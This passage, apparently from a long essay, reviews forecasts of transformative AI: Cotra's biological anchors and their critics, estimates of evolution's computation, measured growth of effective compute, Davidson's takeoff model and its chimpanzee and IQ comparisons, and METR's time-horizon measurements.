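Yudkowsky thought AI could need much less computation than biology uses. Neurons are slow, typically firing no more than 200 times a second, and he estimated the brain is about half a million times less efficient than physics allows. He expected AI earlier than Cotra did, but he gave few dates. *Biological Anchors* mentions that he offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously.

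Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's founders, replied that the anchors were useful for bounding the date of transformative AI rather than pinpointing it. Cotra had described one very expensive way to build it. Karnofsky argued that by the time a developer could afford that method, someone would probably have used it or found a cheaper one.

Yudkowsky replied that a method that takes a lot of computation gives an upper bound only if it works. He suspected that a model like GPT-3, scaled up to the size Cotra had in mind, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. Karnofsky thought that something fairly close to the existing design would probably work, given enough computation and a few decades of improvements.

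Karnofsky has been closer to the truth about the method, and Yudkowsky about the date. In February 2026, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* found that scaling laws had mostly held and that no new approach had replaced deep learning. The closest thing to a new approach was the arrival in 2024 of models that do more computation before answering, which Alexander considers too small a change to explain Cotra's error. Yudkowsky had argued that if deep learning was going to take until the 2050s, people would probably find something better first. Deep learning paid off sooner instead, which also made 2050 too late an estimate.

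Reading Cotra's dates as an upper bound, as Karnofsky's defence does, also makes them less useful. An upper bound of 2050 may still prove correct, but Open Philanthropy could not use it to judge how much sooner AI might arrive, which it needed to know to decide how quickly to spend its money. Cotra had considered calling her dates an upper bound, but treated her median as a central estimate because she decided that the reasons for expecting AI sooner roughly balanced the reasons for expecting delays, such as shortages of data.

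### The cost of the animals' surroundings

Sempere's objection about the animals' surroundings casts doubt even on the evolution anchor, which should be the safest of Cotra's bounds because natural selection did produce human intelligence. A program that learns Go by playing needs a computer to track the board as well as to run the network. Similarly, a simulation of evolving animals would have to include food, weather and predators, or the animals' neurons would have nothing to respond to. Jennifer Lin, who reviewed Cotra's report, added that the animals would need bodies to connect their brains to this world.

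The extra computation could be trivial or enormous. Ahuja and Schmidt calculated that running the hardware for the video game Minecraft throughout the history of nervous systems would take about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, and the hardware for a simulation of the Earth's atmosphere about 4 × 10^29. Both are negligible beside 10^41. But *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* proposes simulating individual molecules. It allows one FLOP a second for each of the 10^28 atoms in each of 10^10 people, then multiplies by a million to cover other life and the environment. Over 10^16 seconds, that comes to 10^60 FLOP.

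Ahuja and Schmidt think one FLOP per atom is probably far too little, since atoms interact, and they call the factor of a million arbitrary. On the other hand, most of the atoms in a human body had nothing to do with the evolution of intelligence. Nobody knows how much detail a simulated world would need, and Ahuja and Schmidt stopped looking for an answer after about 20 hours.

One reader who replied to Sempere calculated how detailed a simulated environment Cotra's figure could cover. The brains perform 10^25 FLOP/s, so another 4 × 10^24 FLOP/s for their surroundings would hardly change the total. Spread over the Earth's surface, that is about 10^12 FLOP/s for every ten-metre square, roughly the power of a good graphics card, but divided among the 10^21 worms it is only a few thousand FLOP/s each. If each worm needed 10^11 FLOP/s of its own, the total would rise to 10^48 FLOP.

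So 10^41 is not a reliable upper bound on the compute needed to rerun evolution. It could still be an upper bound on the compute needed to build AI, because engineers don't have to rerun evolution to build it. A language model trains on text, which takes almost no compute to supply. Engineers who did want to rerun evolution could also use smaller populations than nature's. Sempere himself thought most readers should change their forecasts by between 0.1% and 10%.

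The estimate could also be too low if evolution on Earth was lucky. Ege Erdil put the correction for luck at up to six orders of magnitude, using Robin Hanson's model of how often civilisations arise. In that model, life has to pass through several very unlikely steps, which tend to be evenly spaced, so the last one on Earth would have been about 300 million years ago. Erdil also argued that every ability relevant to general intelligence appeared within the last ten million years. If so, the unlikely steps came long before those abilities, and he thought no correction would be needed. He relied on the same rapid rise as the hominin analogy, but took it as evidence that the final stage of evolution was fairly easy.

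### An estimate from the Earth's energy

Erdil's own estimate of evolution's computation starts from the Earth's energy budget, about 4 × 10^24 joules a year, rather than from a count of animals. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at 3 kelvin takes at least about 3 × 10^-23 joules. Dividing the energy budget by this minimum gives a ceiling of about 10^47 erasures a year.

The true figure must be much lower. Erdil assumed that each FLOP takes 100 to 1,000 erasures, then cut the estimate by another four or five orders of magnitude because real systems use far more than the minimum energy. He cut it by two or three more orders of magnitude because most sunlight does nothing for evolution, and by another two because the Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin. This left roughly 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years.

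Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the theoretical minimum with the energy a human uses for each FLOP the brain performs, counting first the brain's energy use and then the whole body's. Humans probably get more computation per joule than the Earth does on average, so this should still overestimate the total. Their upper bounds were about 6 × 10^40 FLOP using the brain and 2 × 10^40 using the body, slightly below Cotra's 10^41. Their best guesses were 9 × 10^37 and 2 × 10^37, respectively.

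The agreement with Cotra is less impressive than it looks. If a brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts, and the Earth's energy budget powered computation at that efficiency for a billion years, the total would be about 2 × 10^47 FLOP. The published upper bounds are millions of times lower, so they must depend heavily on other assumptions, presumably including how little of the energy supports anything like thinking. Ahuja and Schmidt acknowledged that converting energy into FLOP was "weird" and might be fundamentally flawed. They also cited a range of 10^12 to 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s for the brain's computing power, and this uncertainty affects every anchor.

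Another of their doubts comes from comparing the anchor with GPT-4, which took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. On Cotra's figures, the ancestral population of worms performed that much computation in about two seconds. Two seconds of worm activity would not have produced anything like GPT-4, so FLOP in evolution and FLOP in training are clearly not interchangeable. The anchor could still be an upper bound, but it must be a very loose one.

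### How fast effective compute grew

Alexander's retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, traces Cotra's error to underestimating the growth of effective compute. It uses a 2025 analysis by John Crox, who checked the assumptions in Tom Davidson's extension of Cotra's model against Epoch AI's data. According to the retrospective, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

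The estimate was close on spending and the price of computation, but it left out that developers were also training their largest models for longer. Its bigger error was in algorithms. It assumed they would become 1.3 times as efficient each year, but they became three times as efficient each year. Alexander puts the distance to transformative AI at about 12 orders of magnitude. The table shows how long that would take if growth stayed constant, and how far the date would move if the requirement were wrong by a factor of ten.

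| Assumption | Growth per year | Years to cross 12 orders of magnitude | Effect of a tenfold error in the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| As forecast | 3.6-fold | 21.6 | 1.8 years |
| Correcting only physical computation | 4.7-fold | 17.9 | 1.5 years |
| Correcting only algorithms | 8.3-fold | 13.1 | 1.1 years |
| As measured | 10.7-fold | 11.7 | 1.0 year |

Correcting the estimate of algorithmic progress alone removes most of the error. Cotra had based it mainly on a study of image recognition by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that a network in 2019 needed 44 times less computation than one in 2012 to reach the same accuracy, so the requirement halved about every 16 months. Cotra lengthened this to between two and three years for most anchors, reasoning that progress would be slower on a broad goal than on a single well-defined test. In fact, algorithmic efficiency tripled each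 year, which means the requirement halved every seven or eight months. Later research suggests that algorithms improve fastest on tasks that are still hard, whereas matching a 2012 network had become easy.

Cotra had acknowledged that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. She also capped their total improvement at 1,000-fold for the medium-horizon network. If algorithms improved threefold a year, they would reach that cap in just over six years, or by about 2026.

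A few critics noticed the weakness. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that the forecast of algorithmic progress depended on a single paper, though his main criticism was that the model assumed computers would keep getting cheaper. Marius Hobbhahn, a safety researcher, expected algorithms to improve faster than forecast. He also objected that Cotra's use of single values for such trends, rather than ranges, made very early dates look too unlikely.

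Alexander reports that Davidson's model gives AGI in about 2030 once Crox puts in the measured growth rates, which overstates the effect of those rates. In Crox's calculation, faster growth moves the date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the change comes from lowering the requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, which Crox did because he judged that the models of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. Crox also gives the growth rate in Davidson's original model as 2.5-fold a year, not 3.6-fold. At that rate, growth of 12 orders of magnitude takes about 30 years, which is close to Cotra's original median.

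By 2022 Cotra had moved her median to 2040. A reader of Alexander's newsletter, Astral Codex Ten, pointed out that she gave about five reasons for the change. None of them was simply that algorithms were improving faster.

The measured rate is also open to dispute, because the gain from a new method can vary with the size of the model. Transformers, for example, outperform older designs in large models but not in small ones. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates that agree on gains of about three- or fourfold a year.

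However, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, estimated that the computation needed to match an existing model fell 16- to 60-fold a year for models released between 2023 and 2025. A reader objected in a comment that the result depends largely on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a great deal of computation to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any later model would look efficient by comparison. The objection seems fair if the aim is to measure improvement in the best methods, which is what a forecast like Cotra's needs.

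### When the size of the requirement still matters

The number of years needed to reach a requirement is the distance to it in orders of magnitude, divided by the orders of magnitude gained per year. A tenfold error in the requirement changes the distance by one order of magnitude, but an error in the growth rate changes the time needed for every order of magnitude. This is a good reason for forecasters to have turned from the anchors to growth rates. They can also check a growth rate every year, but they can't check the requirement until someone has built the AI.

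Yudkowsky's imaginary Moravec makes much the same point about tenfold errors, but his forecast still failed because he had the wrong kind of requirement. The evolution anchor shows how large an error of that kind can be. Its compute estimate is about 6.5 orders of magnitude above the medium-horizon network's, which adds 11.7 years at 3.6-fold annual growth and 6.3 years at 10.7-fold. Simulating every molecule would add another 19 orders of magnitude, or more than 18 years even at the faster rate.

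At the measured rate, developers passed the lifetime anchor of 10^28 FLOP in about 2025, and the world economy did not begin growing ten times as fast. They would reach the evolution anchor in the late 2030s if the same growth continued, but it probably cannot continue that long. Crox expected physical computation to keep growing at its current pace only until about 2030, when each leading company would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars. If growth slows, each tenfold increase takes longer, so an error in the estimated requirement shifts the predicted date further.

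Forecasters still estimate the compute requirement, but many now base it on what existing models can do. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes a model of when AI could replace a company's software engineers. The model uses time horizons, the lengths of coding tasks that AI systems can complete, to estimate the effective compute required, so it needs no figure from evolution.

Faster growth also shortens a takeoff even if there is no discontinuity. If valuable AI is four orders of magnitude short of transformative AI, growth of 10.7-fold a year would close the gap in less than four years, rather than the ten that Cotra's assumptions implied.

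## Chimpanzee brains in the compute-based takeoff model

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson, Cotra's colleague at Open Philanthropy, extended her model to cover the length of a takeoff. To do so, he had to estimate the difference in computation between AI that is merely very useful and AI that can do all human cognitive work. No AI was yet useful enough for him to measure this difference directly, so he relied partly on comparing human and chimpanzee brains.

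### How Davidson measures a takeoff

In Davidson's model, a takeoff starts when AI could automate 20% of cognitive tasks and ends when it could automate all of them. A cognitive task is any part of a job that a brain does or that someone could do remotely. Even plumbing includes many, such as looking at a leak and choosing how to fix it. The model weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020.

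In the model, AI "could automate" a task if employers would need less than a year to adapt their work to it, they would profit by doing so, and the world had enough chips to replace everyone doing the task. The definition doesn't require employers to actually adopt the AI, so a takeoff could finish by this measure while most workplaces had changed little.

Davidson calls the 20% starting point "fairly arbitrary". A single success, such as driverless cars, might be enough to reach 5%, and AI might already be transforming the economy at 50%. World output was about $100 trillion a year, and workers received about half of it, so 20% of their tasks were worth about $10 trillion. At the time, AI companies earned between $10 billion and $100 billion a year, which suggested to him that AI could automate less than 1% of tasks.

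### How automation speeds up research

As in Cotra's model, the effective compute of the largest training run depends on spending, the price of computation and the efficiency of algorithms. AI can do more tasks as effective compute rises. A takeoff lasts as long as effective compute takes to grow from the level at which AI can do 20% of tasks to the level at which it can do all of them.

The growth rate changes over time. Investment jumps once AI can automate about 6% of tasks, a point Davidson calls "wake up". For a few years after that, developers can also grow their largest training runs by using a bigger share of the world's chips.

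AI then starts to speed up its own development. If it takes over 20% of the tasks in a research project, the people who did them can move to the other 80%, which then get 1.25 times as much labour. If it takes over half, the remaining tasks get twice as much. AI can also do far more of the automated work than people did, which helps until the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research. Faster research raises effective compute, and AI can then take over more of the research.

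With Davidson's best guess for every input, a takeoff lasts about 12 years without this feedback and about 5 with it. In his 10,000 simulations with varied inputs, the median takeoff lasted 2.9 years, and 80% lasted between 0.8 and 12.5 years.

### The effective FLOP gap

Davidson defines the effective FLOP gap as the ratio of the effective compute needed for AI that can do all cognitive tasks to that needed for AI that can do 20% of them. His best guess is 10,000. He estimates that, with 2020 algorithms, the 20% level would take 10^32 FLOP and the 100% level would take 10^36.

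In a post about the model, Davidson calls this gap "probably the biggest determinant of takeoff speeds". When he varied the inputs one at a time, however, the computation needed for AGI had the largest effect and the gap the second largest. The two are hard to separate, because the requirement for AGI limits the size of the gap. The largest training run at the time had used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP and was well short of the 20% level, so if AGI needed only 10^30 FLOP, the gap would have to be less than 5.5 orders of magnitude.

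### What a chimpanzee's brain implies

Davidson makes the argument from chimpanzees in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, posted in January 2023. He suggests that chimpanzees perhaps could not do as many as 20% of cognitive tasks, "even if they'd been optimized to do so". Humans can do all of them with about three times as many synapses. So an AI model that could do nearly 20% of the tasks might have to become only three times as large to do them all.

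Under a rule called Chinchilla scaling, developers should increase a model's training data in proportion to its size. A model three times larger therefore trains on three times as much data, and it needs three times as much computation for each piece of data. Its training takes nine times as much computation in total, an increase of about one order of magnitude.

Davidson then adjusts for learning time. Chimpanzees mature at about seven and can live to 60, so he estimates that humans have only one to two times as long to learn. Humans therefore got their advantage from a brain three times larger without three times the experience. An AI model three times larger would also get three times the data, so it might improve by more than humans did over chimpanzees, in which case the gap could be less than one order of magnitude. Over a lifetime, a human brain does only three to six times as much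 computation as a chimpanzee's, or 0.5 to 0.8 of an order of magnitude more.

Davidson's longer *Takeoff speeds report* allows that human brains may also have better algorithms, worth perhaps another factor of three. The human brain then counts as about ten times larger, and training a model ten times larger takes 100 times the computation. The report therefore gives a range of one to two orders of magnitude for the chimpanzee comparison.

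Christiano objected that evolution never selected chimpanzees for useful work. The phrase "even if they'd been optimized to do so" answers this objection only by assumption. If chimpanzees bred for office work could do 20% of cognitive tasks, AI could reach the 20% level with less than the equivalent of a chimpanzee's brain, and the gap would be wider.

Davidson also considers rats, which have about a hundredth as many synapses as humans. Allowing for better algorithms might make the difference a thousandfold. He writes that it is "not crazy" to think that rats could do 20% of cognitive tasks if they had been selected for it, which would make the gap four to six orders of magnitude. He finds the chimpanzee comparison more plausible, but nobody has bred either animal for such work. Brain size can support a gap of anything from half an order of magnitude to six, depending on which animal a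 forecaster imagines at the 20% level.

### What brain size and IQ imply

Davidson makes a similar argument from differences between people. After a few hours reading research on brain volume and IQ, he concluded that a brain 10% larger might add about 4.5 IQ points. A tenfold increase in size is about twenty-four successive increases of 10%, so it would add about 110 points, the difference between an IQ of 45 and one of 155. He guesses that a person with an IQ of 45 could do less than 20% of cognitive tasks and a person with an IQ of 155 could do nearly all of them. A model ten times larger needs 100 times the computation, so the gap would be two orders of magnitude.

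He also gives reasons for a smaller figure. People with larger brains do not get more experience, so a brain ten times larger would use only ten times as much computation over a lifetime, which is one order of magnitude. Going from an IQ of 70 to 125 might be enough, which would also halve the gap. Both changes together reduce the gap to half an order of magnitude. In his January post he rounds the effect to five IQ points for each 10% increase in brain size, so he expects a brain three times larger to add about 60 points.

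Davidson calls this "extrapolating heroically", which is fair, because healthy adults' brains do not differ in size by anything like a factor of ten. Chimpanzees provide a simple test of the rule. Their brains are a third the size of a human's, so by this rule their IQ should be about 60 points lower, or roughly 40. But people who score around 40 can usually talk, and no chimpanzee has learned grammar. Brain size therefore cannot account for the whole difference between the species, and a rule based on differences among humans is little help in estimating how far AI has to go.

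The online essay *Scaling laws vs individual differences* describes a pattern across species in which a noticeable gain in intelligence requires a very large number of extra neurons. If AI followed that pattern, the gap would be wider than an estimate based on the IQ figures.

### Evidence for a wider gap

AI is much better at some tasks than others, especially where data are plentiful, where answers are easy to check, or where memorising a lot of information helps. These advantages might let it automate 20% of tasks long before it could do the rest. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* suggests that people may have already used machines to automate more than 80% of the cognitive tasks of 1700, when most people farmed, with methods that did not help with the rest.

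The *Takeoff speeds report* uses language tests to estimate how much the difficulty varies. Lukas Finnveden had extrapolated the scores of OpenAI's GPT models to much larger training runs. In his extrapolation, the models needed about four or five orders of magnitude more training compute to pass 90% on the last test than on the first. Davidson lowered this to three because training methods had improved, then added two because jobs vary more in difficulty than language tests do.

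The amount of computation needed for training also depends on the kind of task. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which learned to play the computer game StarCraft, had about as many parameters as OpenAI's first GPT model but took roughly 20,000 times as much computation to train. Slow feedback could widen the gap further. If some tasks can be trained with feedback every ten seconds and others only with feedback once a month, the intervals differ by about five orders of magnitude.

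Practical difficulties with partial automation, however, suggest a faster takeoff. Suppose every job consists of 90 small tasks out of a possible 100, and an employer cannot use AI for any part of a job until it can do 80 of the 90. If AI learns the tasks in random order, it will be almost useless for a typical job until it has learned nearly 89 of the 100. Most jobs then become open to automation at about the same time, when AI has only about 11 tasks left to learn. Employers could reorganise work to make partial automation easier, but that usually takes decades, which a fast takeoff would not allow.

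Davidson rated how much weight to give each kind of evidence, from one to five. The table shows the kinds he attached a number to.

| Evidence | Best guess for the gap, in orders of magnitude | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Slow feedback on some tasks | More than 5 | 2 |
| Differences between kinds of task | 5 | 4 |
| Improvement within one kind of task | 5 | 3 |
| Animal brain sizes | 3 | 2 |
| Human brain size and IQ | 2 to 3 | 3 |

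He also gave a weight of four to the difficulty of partial automation, but attached no estimate to it. His overall estimate is about four orders of magnitude, with anything from one to eight plausible. Scott Alexander's account of the model, *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, gives the range as one to nine. Davidson got a ceiling of roughly nine by assuming that AI trained with 10^27 FLOP would still fall short of the 20% level.

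The weighted average of the five rows is about 4.2, counting "more than 5" as 5. Leaving out animal brains raises it only to 4.4, and leaving out the IQ evidence as well raises it to 5. So the comparison with other animals has little effect on the central estimate. It affects the low end of the range more, because little else in the evidence supports a gap as small as one order of magnitude.

### Why the brain estimates may be too low

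Davidson acknowledges that both brain arguments ignore AI's uneven abilities "by assuming intelligence is on a one-dimensional spectrum". A pocket calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which a person with an IQ of 45 cannot do, but nobody would assign the calculator an IQ. Alexander makes the same point about language models, which by 2023 could write more coherent and better-spelled essays than some people who hold jobs.

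Davidson illustrates the problem with Moravec's picture of tasks as a landscape and AI's ability as a rising tide. Arithmetic and chess are already under water, while science and art are on high ground. The effective FLOP gap is how far the water has to rise to go from covering 20% of the land to covering all of it.

An outside reviewer of the model applied this picture to chimpanzees in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*. All primates have much the same kind of brain, so the landscape is nearly flat for them. If a primate brain kept growing, it would surpass humans at almost every task at about the same brain size. The landscape is hilly for AI, which has a different design, so AI should become useful in many fields well before it surpasses people in all of them. The reviewer did not consider this argument conclusive, because an AI far enough ahead in some fields might find ways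 around its weaknesses in others.

Davidson allowed for uneven abilities by raising the chimpanzee estimate from between one and two orders of magnitude to about three, and the IQ estimate from about one to between two and three. The reviewer thought he should have gone further. The reviewer argued that if brain sizes give only a lower limit for the gap, averaging them with larger estimates is a mistake, like concluding that a tree is about three and a half metres tall because it is known to be over two and also over five. Davidson should instead use the highest lower limit, in which case the brain evidence would have no effect.

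The reviewer is right about averaging, but the chimpanzee figure may not be a lower limit. If chimpanzees cannot do 20% of tasks, then on a single scale of intelligence the 20% level lies somewhere above them, and the gap is at most the distance from chimpanzees to humans. The gap can be much wider because AI's abilities are uneven, or narrower because partial automation is difficult. The comparison therefore doesn't limit the gap in either direction, and suggests only that the gap would be small if AI were more like a primate.

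### How the size of the gap changes the length of a takeoff

Davidson expected effective compute to grow at least fivefold a year during a takeoff (about 0.7 orders of magnitude), and thought it could grow a hundredfold a year (two orders of magnitude).

| Effective FLOP gap | Years at fivefold growth | Years at hundredfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 order of magnitude | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| 4 orders of magnitude | 5.7 | 2 |
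| 8 orders of magnitude | 11.4 | 4 |

The simple chimpanzee estimate implies a shorter takeoff than Davidson's best guess. The difference is more than four years at fivefold annual growth, about three years at the 10.7-fold growth in Crox's data, and a year and a half at hundredfold growth.

The gap and the growth rate are not independent, however. Developers might gain one or two orders of magnitude just by using more of the world's chips for a single training run, which could cover most of a small gap but little of a large one. In his slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, Davidson pairs a gap of one order of magnitude with very fast growth, which gives a takeoff of six months. He pairs a gap of eight with slow growth of about threefold a year, which gives 16 years.

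A small gap also delays AGI. Suppose AGI needs 10^36 FLOP. With a gap of four orders of magnitude, AI reaches the 20% level at 10^32 FLOP and can speed up research from then on. With a gap of one order of magnitude, it doesn't reach that level until 10^35 FLOP, and people have to do most of the research before then. Davidson found that narrowing the gap enough to shorten takeoff by two years delays its end by three years. So in his model, if the chimpanzee comparison is right, AGI should arrive more suddenly but also later.

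### Davidson's probabilities

Assuming continuous progress, Davidson puts the probability of a takeoff lasting less than a year at about 15%, and less than five years at about 60%. When he also allows for discontinuities and practical delays, he puts it at about 25% for less than a year, 50% for less than three years and 80% for less than ten. He warns that these figures are not robust. They also depend heavily on his high estimate of the compute needed for AGI. If the median requirement were about 10^31 FLOP instead of 10^36, he would put the probability of a takeoff lasting less than a year at about 40%.

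Davidson agrees with Christiano that progress will probably be continuous, but does not conclude that takeoff will be slow. He applied Christiano's test for a slow takeoff to his simulations, checking whether world output doubled over four years before it first doubled in one year. It did in 74% of the simulations with the higher requirement for AGI and 49% with the lower one.

Davidson objects that Yudkowsky's argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* has no timescale. The rise of humans may suggest that better algorithms bring large returns, but Yudkowsky did not estimate how large, or how long AI would take to go from helping with research to doing all of it. The argument is therefore compatible with a takeoff of one year or 30.

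The human case affects one other number in the *Takeoff speeds report*, the probability of a jump worth more than ten years of earlier progress. AI Impacts had found such jumps in about half (20 of 38) of the technological trends it examined. Davidson divided this by four because the researchers had gone looking for jumps. He divided by four again, to about 3%, mainly because AGI is so general and recent AI progress had been smooth. He then doubled it to 6% because of an argument from Soares about chimpanzees and humans.

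By Christiano's reasoning, someone who thinks evolution had an even chance of producing such a leap anyway can at most double their odds because of the human case. So Davidson gave the old analogy reasonable weight, but it added only three percentage points because he started from 3%.

Yudkowsky's side would argue that the analogy matters more than this. Alexander describes the rise of humans as the most popular argument, in debates, for MIRI's view that someone might discover a new kind of AI that works much better than deep learning. Estimates based on the computation that existing methods need would then no longer apply. On this view, the human case is a reason to doubt that Davidson's curve will hold, rather than a reason to adjust its width.

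### Other criticisms of the model

The model calculates how much computation each level of automation needs from two numbers, the requirement for AGI and the gap in orders of magnitude between automating 20% of tasks and AGI. It assumes that going from about 1% of tasks to 20% takes half as many orders of magnitude as going from 20% to 100%. Evidence that the hardest tasks need more computation can therefore lower the model's estimate for the easiest ones, which it should not do. For example, with AGI at 10^36 FLOP and a gap of four, the 20% level is at 10^32 and the 1% level is at 10^30. If new evidence raises the AGI requirement to 10^39 FLOP but leaves the 20% level unchanged, the gap becomes seven and the 1% level falls to about 3 × 10^28.

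Davidson acknowledges that he made the assumption partly for convenience. He thinks the lower stretch is at least as long as the upper one. But using that in the model would often have implied that AI in 2022 could already do much more than 1% of tasks, which its revenues seemed to rule out.

More broadly, the reviewer worried that a new technique might suddenly bring full automation in a way the model could not represent. The reviewer's example was chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a language model to write out its reasoning before it answers. The reviewer regarded this as a new kind of ability, not just a more efficient use of computation, and would not have been shocked if a similar technique had brought full automation within a few years. But if the model's assumptions held, the reviewer expected a slower takeoff than Davidson did, because the reviewer thought the gap was probably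 wider than four orders of magnitude.

The model also leaves out the supply of good data. In *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds (2023)*, Trent Kannegieter gives five arguments for expecting AGI later than Davidson does, including a concern about the quality of training data. AI can generate more data, but Kannegieter questions whether the examples would be realistic enough and appear in realistic enough proportions. The chimpanzee estimate assumes that a model three times larger can train on three times as much data. If good data run short, using ten times as much computation might not produce the expected improvement.

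Alexander was more concerned about how many inputs a forecaster has to choose. The model has 16 main inputs and about 50 others, and a forecaster who gets a strange result can keep adjusting them until the result looks reasonable. He suspected this is why forecasts of when AGI will arrive tend to match current opinion. He was less worried about the estimate of takeoff speed, because there was no settled opinion for it to match. He also thought the model's date for the jump in investment, around 2034, already looked much too late in June 2023.

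The reviewer suggested running the model from 2012 to see how well it predicted the next ten years, and picking out its earliest surprising predictions so that people could check them. Checking the gap itself would be harder. Davidson accepts that measuring the share of cognitive tasks AI could automate would mean going through the tasks people do and making many arbitrary judgements.

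## Forecasting by extending measured trends

Davidson compared brain sizes partly because, in 2023, he had no direct measurement of how much AI's abilities improved with more computation. Forecasters who extend a measured trend need no biological comparison. They choose a measure of AI's ability, fit a growth rate to past models, and extend the line to a level that would matter. Cotra had avoided this approach because forecasters disagreed about how to measure ability, and the first widely read attempt at it after her forecast did not really solve that problem.

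### Aschenbrenner's orders of magnitude

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that forecast AI progress by counting orders of magnitude of effective compute. He estimated that GPT-4 used 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude more effective compute than GPT-2, which OpenAI had released four years earlier. He expected another three to six by the end of 2027, plus gains from turning chatbots into agents that can use a computer. He thought it plausible that AI would then do the work of an AI researcher.

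Aschenbrenner compared the models to children of different ages because an order of magnitude of computation does not correspond to any particular kind of work. He likened GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to a child in primary school and GPT-4 to a bright secondary-school pupil. On this scale, which replaced the series of animals in older arguments, another step of the same size would lead to something like an expert. But GPT-4 knew far more law and medicine than any pupil, and it could not learn a new job over a summer as many pupils can. His forecast therefore depended on a judgement about how the models compared with children, as well as on the measurable growth in computation.

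### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, uses a unit that is easier to interpret, the time a task takes a skilled person. Ngo had proposed the idea in 2023, and Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) applied it to 170 tasks, mostly in software or machine learning, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. One of the shortest tasks, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes three seconds, and the longest takes 30 hours. METR chose length partly because AI agents seemed to have more trouble stringing many steps together than completing any single step (*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, 2025).

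Professionals with about five years' experience attempted most of the tasks, and the researchers took the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, for example, the task counts as two hours long. Each AI then attempted each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted this curve to its results:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the AI's chance of success and t is the task's length for a person. The function σ turns any number into a probability and equals one half at zero, so p is 50% when t equals h. The fitted value of h is the AI's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than those at 50%. If the factor is five, an AI with a two-hour 50% horizon has an 80% chance of completing a 24-minute task and a 20% chance of completing a ten-hour one.

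A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. AIs are usually several times faster at the tasks they complete. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and results on individual tasks vary. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it always succeeded at around a third of the tasks near that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand copies of an AI could each solve one.

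Finally, Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons against the models' release dates. GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds in 2019, and OpenAI's o3 had one of 110 minutes in 2025. On the fitted line, the horizon doubled every 207 days, about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Extending the line to 167 hours, a working month, gave a central date of mid-2029. They added that models could reach that horizon in about 2027 if the faster growth of 2024 and early 2025 continued.

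### The figures for 2026

Time horizons continued to grow at a faster rate. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at around 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In January 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon, at about five hours. Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than 40. Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for the next model, Opus 4.6. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that her forecasts already seemed much too conservative.

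By then METR had too few long tasks to measure the best models well. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR labelled all measurements above 16 hours unreliable. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

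At that rate, the horizon grows tenfold a year. Going from a working week to a working month takes about 2.1 doublings, or seven and a half months, so AI would reach a one-month horizon around the middle of 2027, two years earlier than the central estimate made in 2025.

### Combining many tests into one index

Software tasks are a narrow basis for forecasting AI in general. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index instead combines many benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, into one score per model. Not every model has been run on every benchmark, so Epoch estimates the difficulty of the benchmarks and the ability of the models together. If models A and B have both been run on an easy benchmark, and B and C on a hard one, B's results allow a comparison between A and C. Epoch can therefore track progress over many years, even though each benchmark stops being useful once the best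 models get nearly everything right.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, point out that the index can combine so many benchmarks because it does not tie ability to an outside measure such as human working time. This also makes its points hard to interpret. A forecaster could extend the index to 2028 and still not know what a model with the projected score could do. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest scores on the index, met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

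The choice of scale also affects whether progress looks steady. If four successive models score 1, 2, 3 and 4, their scores lie on a straight line. Scores of 2, 4, 8 and 16 would rank the models in the same order but make progress look like it's accelerating. Anyone who extends an index therefore needs a reason to think that equal steps on its scale mean equal gains. Human working time has a meaning outside the tests, but equal multiples of it may not be equal gains either.

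### What extrapolation assumes about thresholds

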